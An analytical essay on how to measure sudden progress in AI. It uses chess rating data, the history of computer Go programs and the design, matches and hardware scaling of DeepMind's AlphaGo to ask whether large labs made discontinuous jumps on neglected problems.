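# When large labs entered neglected AI problems: Go, poker, protein structure and StarCraft before the era of large language models

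## What counts as a neglected problem and how a jump is measured

Between 2015 and 2020, artificial intelligence programs made sudden gains on four problems that small groups of researchers had worked on for years. AlphaGo beat the best human players of Go, the East Asian board game. AlphaStar beat professionals at StarCraft II, a video game of real-time strategy. AlphaFold came first in the 2018 and 2020 rounds of CASP, a blind contest in predicting a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence. All three programs came from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In poker, programs from the University of Alberta and Carnegie Mellon University beat professionals. Poker is a useful comparison because university groups led that work.

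To judge from these cases whether a large laboratory can solve, within a year or two, almost any problem that few people have worked on, we need to know how much work had gone into each problem beforehand and how far the new result exceeded what earlier work was already on course to reach.

### Three kinds of neglect

A neglected problem has a recognised measure of progress, but few people work on it, or those who do have little computing power or have not yet tried the newest methods. Without a measure, there is no earlier trend to compare a result with, and the first serious attempt at almost anything looks like a leap. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and likely course of AI, discusses this difficulty in the case of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi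 by one method. AlphaZero may have been far ahead of anything before it at playing several games with a single system, but AI Impacts left open whether anyone had been trying to do that.

A problem can be famous, have a clear measure and carry prize money, and still have only a few dozen people working on it, as computer Go did. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) names nine Go programs written by individuals or pairs and five by university groups. Until 2000, the Ing Cup competition offered programs larger prizes for beating strong young human players with smaller head starts.

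Computing power is separate from the number of researchers, since a large research community may run its programs on ordinary desktop machines while one person may use a big cluster.

Newer methods go untried when an idea proves itself in one field and nobody has yet carried it into another. For these cases the idea was mostly the neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, which training changes little by little to reduce the program's errors. In 2012 a network called AlexNet made important progress in labelling photographs, and from then on every problem that had not yet met a large neural network was neglected in this sense. There are several ways to train one:

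- In supervised learning the network sees examples with the right answers attached, such as Go positions together with the moves that strong players chose.
- In reinforcement learning the program acts, receives a reward (a won game, say), and shifts towards the actions that led to it.
- Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is the program itself or an earlier version of it. The program needs no human game records, because more computing power produces more games.

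Different kinds of neglect call for different remedies. Money can supply people and machines, and anyone who knew how performance responds to effort could have roughly forecast the improvement. Nobody knows whether a method will transfer until someone tries it. Small groups can also use a published method, though, and might have reached the same result on their own a few years later. A large laboratory tends to bring people, machines and methods together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

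The Paris Gun is an example of a jump that came from a change in what people wanted. In 1918 the German army used it to fire shells about 25 miles into the air, an advance that AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) equates to 227 years of earlier progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but was not worth building until the Germans wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians. It also lists, among the questions its data had not yet answered, whether jumps come more easily in trends that people put little effort into improving. Answering that question for AI requires judging whether a problem was neglected without considering how easily it was later solved, because if problems are called neglected only after they are solved, neglected problems will always seem easy to solve.

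### Elo ratings

Results in games often come as Elo ratings, which place players on a scale where only differences have meaning. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. In Go, where draws hardly occur, the expected score is the probability of winning. Take a lead of 100 points. Then 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives 64 percent. That happens to be close to what Go programs of the late 2000s gained from a doubling of computing power: Grace reports roughly 100 points per doubling in the middle of the range, with smaller gains higher up.

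Only differences between ratings count, so a rating of 3,000 on one list need not equal 3,000 on another. The choice of opponents also matters. According to *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a forum post on chess programs, testing a program against other versions of itself inflates its apparent gains.

### Years of progress

AI Impacts calls a jump a discontinuity and measures it in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts with a stretch of past results that seems to follow one trend. The progress between the first and last points, divided by the years between them, gives the yearly rate. Dividing the new gain by that rate converts it into years of progress, and subtracting the years since the last point gives the size of the jump. If progress had been running at two units a year, a rise from 600 units to 800 would equal 100 years of progress.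 If the 600-unit result was five years old, the jump would be 95 years. AI Impacts records jumps of ten years or more as substantial and those of a hundred or more as large. It calls a jump robust only if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

Measuring jumps in years puts ships, explosives and chess programs on one scale, but it also hides a good deal of judgement, as AI Impacts' own chess series shows. The series records the best program's rating at the end of each year on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against one another in thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* gives a jump of four years in 2008. Its page on AGI describes what must be the same event as a jump in 2007 of "a bit over five years".

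The two figures differ because they use different definitions of a jump's size. The best program stood at 1,631 in 1984, at 2,935 at the end of 2007 and at 3,238 at the end of 2008. Progress up to 2007 therefore averaged 56.7 points a year, and the 303-point gain in 2008 equals 5.3 years of progress at that rate. The page on AGI defines the size of a jump as the years of past progress needed for the same improvement, which gives 5.3. The methodology also subtracts the one year that had passed, which leaves 4.3. The gain came in 2008, but the steep part of the graph starts at the 2007 point, which probably explains the discrepancy in the date.

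So far this is bookkeeping. The choice of the earlier period makes a bigger difference:

| Period that sets the earlier rate | Elo points a year | Gain of 303 points, in years | After subtracting one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–2007 | 56.7 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 1985–2007 | 50.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 2001–2007 | 37.7 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

The data don't show which row is right. In 2007, someone who judged by the previous six years would have expected slower progress than someone who judged by the whole series, and so would have been more surprised. All three rows are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so the broad conclusion about chess holds in each case. But there is no point in arguing over whether the jump was four years or seven, because the answer depends on which years are used to set the trend.

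Chess is also an easy case, because the series is close to a straight line. Grace remarks that it was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. Where the shape of the curve is in doubt, the measured size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve is fitted. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that warships of the period seem to have followed.

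A plateau, a period in which the best result hardly improves, causes a different problem, because the size of the jump after it depends on which results are recorded. Suppose scores on an invented benchmark rise from 0 to 40 in ten years, stay at 40 for nine more, and reach 80 in year 20. If the record contains only improvements, the last point before year 20 is in year 10, and the earlier rate is four points a year. The gain of 40 is then worth ten years of progress and took ten years, so there is no jump. If a contest in year 19 also recorded 40, the average rate falls to 2.1 points a year. The same gain is then worth 19 years of progress but took one year, so the jump is 18 years. Measured against the plateau alone, the earlier rate is zero and the jump is infinite. AI Impacts openly accepts the first of these consequences and does not count a century of stagnation followed by a century's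 worth of progress as a discontinuity. CASP has measured progress on proteins every two years since 1994, so the problem arises there, and it is safer to give the gain in points as well as in years.

The scale used to measure a jump also matters. GDT_TS, CASP's main accuracy score, has a maximum of 100, and a poker program's win rate depends on its opponents, so neither works quite like an Elo rating.

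### The effort-adjusted trend

Measuring a jump in years of progress accounts for time but not for the resources used. Grace explains that most of her own data cover results rather than effort because, even when one person owns a chess program, it is hard to know how many hours went into it or how many of its ideas came from other people. She therefore assumes that effort stays roughly stable over a few years and tentatively attributes sudden progress to other causes. This assumption is reasonable for most of the trends she studied, but it fails when a large laboratory enters a field.

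The effort-adjusted trend is the trend in performance after allowing for changes in people, computing power and data. Suppose performance on a task rises by 10 points with every doubling of effort, and effort doubles every five years. Observers who see only the results will report steady progress of two points a year. If a newcomer then arrives with 16 times the previous effort, which is four doublings, performance rises by 40 points, and the observers see 20 years of progress at once. But there is no jump on the effort-adjusted trend, because each doubling of effort still adds 10 points.

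If the newcomer had gained 60 points instead, the extra effort would account for 40. The remaining 20, equal to ten years of progress at the old pace, would come from better ideas or better organisation. Anyone who knew the slope and the budget could have predicted the 40 points, and a second gain of that size would take another sixteenfold increase, to 256 times the original effort. The other 20 points were not predictable from the trend, but they may take little effort to repeat once others know how.

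Real cases are harder to measure because hardware and software can improve at once, as they did in the chess jump of 2008. That year the Swedish testers moved to machines with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points, according to Grace. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists showed large jumps at around that date without a change of hardware, so the software had improved as well. Subtracting the 120 points leaves 183 for software. The earlier trend must also exclude hardware gains, or the software jump would look too small by comparison. From 2001 to 2007, the leading program on the Swedish list ran on the same type of processor every year and gained 37.7 points a year from software alone. On that basis the jump is 3.9 years, against 7.0 before the adjustment.

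Researchers can directly test how much of a gain came from faster hardware and how much from better software if the old software still runs. The post on benchmarking an old chess engine compares versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021, a period in which a good home computer became about eight times faster at running it. The faster machine alone gave the old version 189 points, which is half of the gap between the versions on one estimate (379 points) and 30 percent on another (631 points). The old version needed about 32 times the computing power to match the new one.

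Even this is incomplete. Another post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, points out that some of the knowledge inside a modern program, such as its tables of solved endgames and its learned rules of thumb, itself came from large computers. Counting such knowledge as human ingenuity overstates what the researchers contributed. The problem is greater for programs that learn by self-play. They may run on modest machines once finished, but training them takes a great deal of computing power, so the accounts need figures for both training and running.

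### Five facts about each case

Comparing Go, poker, proteins and StarCraft on these terms takes the same five facts about each:

1. The earlier rate of progress, with the period it covers, since in chess the choice of period alone moves the jump from 4.3 years to 7.0.
2. The effort before the jump: how many people worked on the problem, for how long, and on what machines.
3. The effort after the newcomer arrived, in the same units where possible, with computing power for training kept apart from computing power for play.
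4. The ideas already in print. If the decisive ones were public, smaller groups could have used them, and the newcomer may have brought the result forward by only a few years.
5. The size of the jump, in the problem's own units and in years, and how much of it remains once the extra effort has been allowed for.

The second and third are the hardest to find. Labs publish their scores more readily than their staffing, and hobbyists don't record their hours, so for most of the cases the effort-adjusted trend can only be a rough estimate.

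## Computer Go before AlphaGo, 2006–2015

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player who encloses a group of enemy stones removes it from the board. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan or higher. Professionals have their own dan scale, from 1 to 9. To even out a game, the weaker player may start with handicap stones on the board, about one for each amateur grade between the players.

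According to Grace, Go programs gained about one stone a year on average in the three decades up to 2013. Progress was fast between 2008 and 2012, but the best public results then hardly improved for almost four years. AlphaGo beat its first professional in October 2015, towards the end of that plateau.

### Why chess methods did not work

A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, largely by adding up the values of the pieces. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) gives the number of possible moves as one common explanation for why this approach failed in Go. The first player can choose among 361 points, and the number of possible moves stays in the hundreds until late in the game, compared with perhaps 50 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means about 6 million sequences with 50 choices per move,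 and 3.9 billion with 250.

The other difficulty is judging who is ahead. Counting stones gives little indication of this in Go, and one added stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Nobody had found a quick rule that did better. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) recall in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that many researchers had concluded that a program could not even learn one.

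Extra processing power therefore hardly improved Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Progress in the Ing Cup's challenge games had already slowed. Programs beat strong young players with a 17-stone handicap in 1991 and an 11-stone handicap in 1997, but lost all nine games played at nine stones between 1998 and 2000.

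### Monte Carlo tree search

Programmers avoided the scoring problem by using playouts, in which the program plays both sides to the end of the game, at random or by some fast rule, and records the winner. If Black wins 70 percent of the playouts from one position and 40 percent from another, the first position is probably better for Black.

Random players make terrible moves, though, so a trap that any sensible opponent would avoid can look like a good idea. Monte Carlo tree search reduces this problem by spending more playouts on the stronger moves and replies. The program keeps a tree of positions, with the number of playouts through each one and the number of wins, and repeats four steps thousands of times before it makes a move:

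1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position with an untried move.
2. Expansion: it adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Simulation: it runs a playout from the new position.
4. Backing up: it returns along the same path and updates the playout and win counts at every position.

Rémi Coulom built a search of this kind into his program Crazy Stone in 2006. In September of that year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, which gave a rule for the selection step. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), picks the move with the highest value of

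*w*/*n* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of playouts through the move, *w* is how many of them the player choosing the move won, and *N* is the number of playouts through the position as a whole. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves with few playouts, and the constant *c* sets its weight.

Suppose a position has had 100 playouts, of which move A has won 60 out of 80 and move B has won 12 out of 20. If *c* is 1, A gets 0.75 + 0.24 = 0.99 and B gets 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08. The program tries B next, although A has the better record, because 20 playouts are not much evidence against B. If B then loses three playouts in a row, its value drops to 0.97 and the program returns to A. If *c* were 0.5, A would start ahead, by 0.87 to 0.84.

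When its time is up, the program usually plays the move with the most playouts. UCT also made additional hardware useful again, since many processors can search the same tree at once.

The search still benefits from knowing which moves are worth examining. According to Maddison and colleagues, most of the progress in the years before 2014 came from adding such knowledge. Crazy Stone, for example, used a large collection of patterns from expert games to guide its search.

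### From nine stones to four

The table gives a selection of handicap games from computer-go.info, where Nick Wedd lists public matches between people and programs.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap stones | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 | Program |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 | Program |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 | Program |
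| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 | Program |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 | Program |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 3 | Professional |
| November 2015 | DolBaram | Lian Xiao, 7 dan | 5 | Professional |
| March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | 3 | Program |

The handicap fell by five stones in less than four years and then stayed at four. Single games against different people are weak evidence, but one professional, Chun-Hsun Chou (9 dan), played the programs often enough to serve as a check. In February 2009 he gave MoGo seven stones and won three games out of four. He gave Zen four stones in June 2012 and lost, then gave it four again in 2015 and won. In July 2016 he gave Zen three stones and lost.

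Ratings on KGS, an internet server where people and programs play one another, show the same trend. *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a blog post, puts Zen at 1 dan in 2009. The forum user yoyoma reported in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that in August 2010 Zen became the first program to hold 3 dan, and that a version of it, Zen19D, was holding 5 dan by June 2011. In March 2012, yoyoma (2012) announced in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* that Zen19D had reached 6 dan. It won 62 percent of its first 58 rated games at that rank.

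Zen19D played very fast games, which suit programs, and programs were usually estimated to be about one stone weaker in slower games. Zen's win against Takemiya that month fits this estimate. Zen was playing at about five and a half dan under computer-go.info's assumptions that a top professional equals an amateur 9 dan and that a four-stone handicap is worth three and a half stones.

No program reached 7 dan on KGS until 28 January 2016, three years and ten months later. Some progress in between may have gone unnoticed, because ranks and handicaps show only gains of about a whole stone. Elo ratings would have been a finer measure, but the server on which programs played one another for these ratings was down from 2012 to 2015 (Yamashita 2020, *CGOS max rating graph*). Still, at the pace of 2008 to 2012, programs would have gained about five stones in those three years and ten months, which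 would have been hard to miss. Progress therefore did plateau, though only for a short time, after a period of unusually fast gains.

### The people and machines behind the programs

Coulom developed Crazy Stone over seven years, according to The Escapist. A single programmer developed Zen as a commercial project, and Hideki Kato joined him to build Zen19D. In 2011, Zen19D ran on six ordinary PCs with a total of 26 processor cores. Zen ran on 22 cores when it beat Takemiya.

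University groups did have access to far bigger machines. When MoGo beat Kim in 2008, it ran on a supercomputer with 800 nodes of four cores each. A month later Crazy Stone, on eight cores, beat Aoba with eight stones. By computer-go.info's conversion of ranks and handicaps, the two wins point to playing strengths within a third of a stone of each other, although MoGo had 400 times as many cores. The comparison is rough, because a win sets only a lower limit on a program's strength, but it suggests that a bigger computer alone would not have made the programs of that time much stronger.

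Computer Go was therefore short of people more than of machines, and those people had been improving the same basic search since 2006.

### The first large neural networks for Go

A neural network can choose a move by recognising shapes, without reading ahead. The standard exercise is move prediction, in which a program predicts the next move from a position in a game between good players. Crazy Stone's patterns were right 35 percent of the time, and a small network did about equally well in 2008.

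In December 2014 two groups independently published results with much larger networks. Both used convolutional networks, the same type as AlexNet. These apply small filters across the whole board, so they can detect a shape wherever it occurs.

Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, trained an eight-layer network for about four days on one graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The network predicted 41.1 percent of moves in professional games and 44.4 percent in games from KGS. It beat GNU Go, a program without Monte Carlo search, in 85 to 91 percent of games, but beat Fuego, which used tree search, in only 12 to 14 percent. They estimated the network's rank at 4 to 5 kyu.

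Maddison and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and Google, trained a 12-layer network on 160,000 KGS games using 50 GPUs. It predicted 55.2 percent of moves. Aja Huang, a team member and 6-dan amateur, predicted 52 percent on a sample of the same positions. Part of the network's lead over the Edinburgh network came from its input, which included how recently each stone had been played. Clark and Storkey had deliberately left this out because a network might simply learn to play near the last move. Removing such information from the 2008 network had cut its accuracy from 34.6 to 21.8 percent.

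Network size also made a great difference. The smallest network that Maddison and colleagues tried, with three layers, predicted 37.5 percent of moves and won 3 percent of its games against GNU Go, while the largest won 97 percent. The largest network also played about level with Pachi, a strong tree-search program, when Pachi had 10,000 playouts per move, but won only 11 percent of games when Pachi had 100,000. With tree search added, the network beat the version without search in 87 percent of games.

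At Facebook, Tian and Zhu developed darkforest, a family of Go programs described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015). They trained each network for around two weeks on four GPUs in a single machine. The stronger versions predicted the next three moves instead of one. Accuracy rose only slightly, to about 57 percent, but the best version won 73 percent of its games against Pachi at 100,000 playouts. One or two critical moves can decide a game, so average accuracy is a poor guide to strength. Without any search, that version held a 3 dan rank on the KGS Go server.

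With tree search added, Darkforest became darkfmcts3, which held 5 dan and used 44 GPUs to play. Brundage's March 2016 essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* counts this as a gain of two or three dan within a few months, by one or two people. It also records that Zen19X, another version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because it now used neural networks. Zen19X ran on one server with two processors. Some forum members doubted its rank at first, when it had played only one even game against a 7-dan player, but within days it had beaten two 8-dan players, at least one of them with a small advantage in the scoring.

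When AlphaGo played its match, the best public rank for a Go program was still 6 dan, unchanged since 2012. Zen19X reached 7 dan almost four months later, one day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory. Small teams were thus moving past 6 dan within little more than a year of the 2014 papers, so part of AlphaGo's improvement over the programs of 2012 was already under way elsewhere.

### Forecasts before AlphaGo

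Brundage collects three forecasts of when programs would overtake the best human players.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, author of the Go program Aya | 2011 | Extrapolated trend | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | Judgement | About ten years away |
| Michael Bowling, who worked on poker programs at Alberta | 2015 | Judgement | At most five years away |

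AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. Yamashita's prediction was therefore off by about a year, and Bowling's was correct. Coulom, who developed Go programs himself, had predicted a date about eight years too late.

The trend did not predict AlphaGo. In 2011 the best program was at 5 dan on KGS, four stones below a top professional if we count the professional as an amateur 9 dan. At one stone a year, programs would have closed that gap in 2015, the date Yamashita forecast. But the trend stalled the year after he made his forecast. From 6 dan there were three stones left, and at the pace of the following years, one rank in almost four years, they would have taken nearly twelve years. Coulom's forecast of a decade was reasonable given the plateau. Brundage thinks that Yamashita would probably have adjusted his own forecast if he had repeated the exercise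 in 2015.

Other forecasts from the period were either too long or too short. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a mailing-list post, Hearn estimated 32 years for an even game against any professional, assuming that Monte Carlo methods would not improve. He found this surprisingly long, since ten years seemed intuitively reasonable. When yoyoma asked forum members in March 2012 how long a program would need to reach a consistent 7 dan, 22 of the 27 who voted said less than two years. Nobody chose three to five years, which was how long Zen19X, the first program to reach that level, took.

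According to Brundage, game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo became public generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar organisation could speed up progress in Go. They gave no date, but they had identified a factor that could not be extrapolated from the work of one- and two-person teams.

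## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2015–2017

A team at DeepMind was probably already making such an effort. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) presented AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Its 20 authors include all four who had published the 12-layer move-prediction network in December 2014.

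AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move, so the search can concentrate on a few of the roughly 250 moves available. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can evaluate it without playing the game to the end.

### Training the networks

DeepMind first used supervised learning to train a 13-layer policy network on about 28 million positions from KGS games between players of 6 to 9 dan. Training took around three weeks on 50 GPUs.

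AlphaGo was hardly better at predicting moves than a network its own team had published a year earlier. That 2014 network, from Toronto and Google, predicted 55.2 percent of moves, and the version AlphaGo used in its matches predicted 55.4 percent. AlphaGo's most accurate version reached 57.0 percent, which Silver and colleagues compare with 44.4 percent for the best network from another research group, the one in Edinburgh. The extra accuracy came from a wider network that averaged its answers over eight rotated and reflected copies of the board. This network needed 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5, and AlphaGo won only 5 percent of its games when using it against the standard version.

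Predicting a strong amateur's move is a different task from winning, so DeepMind copied the policy network and trained the copy further by self-play. The copy played 1.28 million games in one day, again on 50 GPUs, against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Varying the opponents kept it from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version.

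The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without any search, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi at 100,000 playouts per move. The 2014 network had won 11 percent of such games. Facebook's best network, developed at about the same time as AlphaGo and trained only on human games, won 73 percent. Self-play made a clear difference, but a smaller one than the comparison with the 2014 network suggests.

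The value network was the newer component. Earlier researchers had trained networks to evaluate Go positions, but only on small boards, where their programs played at the level of weak beginners. DeepMind first tried training on the KGS games and found that the network memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and have the same result, so the network could match a position to a game in its training data and reproduce that game's result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

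To reduce overfitting, DeepMind trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. In each game, a network trained on human games played the opening moves, the program made one random move, and a network trained through self-play finished the game. After a week of training on 50 GPUs, the value network had an error of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data. A single evaluation was nearly as accurate as averaging playouts by the self-play network and used 15,000 times less computation.

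### The search

To choose which move to explore next, AlphaGo uses a variant of the selection rule described earlier for UCT. It picks the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* *P* √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and *n* and *N* count the playouts through the move and the position, as before. DeepMind set the constant *c* to 5.

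Suppose a position has had 100 playouts. Move A has a probability of 0.40, an average of 0.30 and 60 playouts, so its value is 0.30 + 0.33 = 0.63. Move B has a probability of 0.10, an average of 0.10 and 5 playouts, so its value is 0.10 + 0.83 = 0.93. The program therefore explores B. If B's average doesn't improve, its value falls below A's after four more playouts. A move with a probability of 0.001, no playouts and a starting average of 0 has a value of only 0.05, so the search may never try it, whereas UCT tries every legal move at least once.

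When the search reaches the end of a path through its tree, it evaluates the position there in two ways and combines them:

*V* = (1 − *λ*) *v* + *λz*

Here *v* is the value network's estimate and *z* is the result of one fast playout, 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaGo weighted the two equally, with *λ* set to 0.5. The playouts used a crude pattern-based rule that predicted 24.2 percent of human moves but chose a move in 2 microseconds.

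In this search, the policy network trained on human games worked better than the self-play version, even though the latter was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves, whereas self-play concentrates on a single best one. The finished program therefore used the network trained on human games to propose moves and a network trained on self-play games to judge positions.

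DeepMind tested how much each component contributed by removing them in turn and running a tournament at five seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Versions without the policy network suggested moves with a pattern-based rule that took less computation.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
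| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, without any search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

On the same scale, Crazy Stone had 1,929 points and Zen 1,888. AlphaGo without its value network was 487 points ahead of Crazy Stone. That version combined a policy network with playouts, as Facebook and the 2014 team had already done publicly. The value network, which no other program had, added another 474 points. So about half of the single-machine lead came from an unusually good implementation of a published method.

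Brundage writes that AlphaGo surpassed all existing programs even without tree search. But the policy network alone, playing without search, was rated 1,517 points, lower than some earlier programs. He may have been thinking of the version without playouts, which still used tree search and outranked every earlier program.

### The matches

| Opponent | Date | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, European champion, professional 2 dan | 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 |
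| Lee Sedol, professional 9 dan | 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 |
| Leading professionals, online | January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 60–0 |
| Ke Jie, world number one | 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 3–0 |

Fan Hui also played five informal games at a faster pace and won two. AlphaGo won eight of the ten games overall. That is a convincing result against a professional of modest rank, but it does not suggest that the program was far stronger than any human. DeepMind kept the result quiet until the paper came out on 27 January 2016.

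The dates of the games against Lee (9, 10, 12, 13 and 15 March) come from Wikipedia, which also repeats a report in *The Economist* that AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs in that match. But Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind write in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. The figures in *The Economist* match the largest cluster in the 2016 paper's hardware tests, so the newspaper probably took them from there.

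Other programs didn't catch up with AlphaGo quickly. In June 2016, eight months after AlphaGo's games with Fan Hui, Crazy Stone lost an even game to Hajin Lee, a 3-dan professional, according to computer-go.info.

### The jump in Elo points and in years

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and was rated 961 Elo points above Crazy Stone. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on a cluster and was rated 3,140, or 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. DeepMind equates 230 points with one dan rank on the KGS server, so these leads are worth about 4.2 and 5.3 ranks.

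The number of years the larger lead represents again depends on which earlier period's rate of progress is used. A program first held 6 dan on KGS in March 2012, 3.6 years before the match with Fan Hui, and the last column subtracts those 3.6 years.

| Earlier pace | Ranks a year | Gain of 5.3 ranks, in years | After subtracting 3.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three decades up to 2013 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
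| August 2008 to March 2012 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| March 2012 to January 2016 | 0.26 | 20 | 17 |

AlphaGo's jump exceeded AI Impacts' ten-year threshold only when measured against the plateau after 2012. If the fast progress of 2008 to 2012 had continued, Go programs would have reached AlphaGo's level at almost exactly the same time.

Even 5.3 ranks may be too many, because ratings from games between programs tend to exaggerate differences. Brundage places Lee Sedol near 3,500 on this scale, well above the October 2015 version of AlphaGo. If a top professional equals an amateur 9 dan, as computer-go.info assumes, that version was less than three ranks above the 6-dan programs. Handicap games suggest a somewhat larger gap. On a single machine, AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones, worth three free moves under the rules DeepMind used, and still won 77 percent of the games. A gain of three to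 five ranks fits all the evidence. At the plateau's pace, even three ranks would have taken about eight years.

### The same comparison on similar hardware

DeepMind measured AlphaGo's strength on different hardware, at two seconds per move. Brundage used these results to ask how much of AlphaGo's lead over rival programs would have remained on hardware like theirs.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
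|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 252 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 809 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 921 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 1,239 |

Brundage's hardware figures agree with the paper. The version with one GPU was only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and the largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The comparison is approximate because Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and Zen on 8, both without GPUs and with five seconds per move. A lead of 252 Elo points means winning about 81 percent of games and is roughly one dan rank, which had taken other programs almost four years to gain.

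His conclusion depends heavily on the choice of one GPU. Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, more than half the difference between the weakest and strongest versions in the table. With one GPU, the policy and value networks had to share a chip, which probably kept the rest of the program waiting. A university group or a commercial Go programmer could have afforded a machine with two GPUs in 2015, and AlphaGo already had two thirds of the lead on such a machine that it had with 176 GPUs.

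A larger computer would not have done much for the older programs either. At the 100 points per doubling that Grace reports for Go programs of the late 2000s, Crazy Stone would have needed nearly 800 times its processors to gain 961 points, and returns diminish at higher levels. Facebook's darkfmcts3 is an even better test. It had a policy network and, by Brundage's count, 64 GPUs in its biggest version, but was ranked only 5 dan. Brundage thought the best comparison would be with darkfmcts3 on equal hardware, but Facebook had taken it offline after AlphaGo's victory.

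The cluster improved AlphaGo less than the cluster's size suggests. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, with 40 times as many CPUs, added 278 rating points, or about 54 for each doubling of the GPUs. Hardware alone therefore accounts for only a minor part of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs. The cluster may still have decided the match with Fan Hui, who was rated 2,908. AlphaGo was about level with him on a single machine and 232 points ahead on the cluster.

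### Whether AlphaGo came a decade early

In the paper's abstract, DeepMind describes beating a professional as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". The claim later came up in the debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano over how suddenly AI will advance. Silver and colleagues cite three sources for it. Two, from 2000 and 2002, are poor evidence of what anyone expected in 2015. The third is the 2014 *Wired* article in which Coulom gave his forecast of about ten years.

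Brundage, writing just before the match with Lee, argues that people should have been less surprised by AlphaGo. Besides hardware, he points to the size of its team, which had 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two for earlier programs. Several team members, including David Silver and Aja Huang, already knew computer Go well, and their knowledge shaped the design. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing program for Atari video games to Go unchanged.

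He also mentions data, since AlphaGo learned from a large collection of KGS games. Those games do little to explain its lead over other groups, though, because Clark and Storkey had trained on KGS games too. The 30 million self-play games explain more of the lead, since nobody else had made anything comparable.

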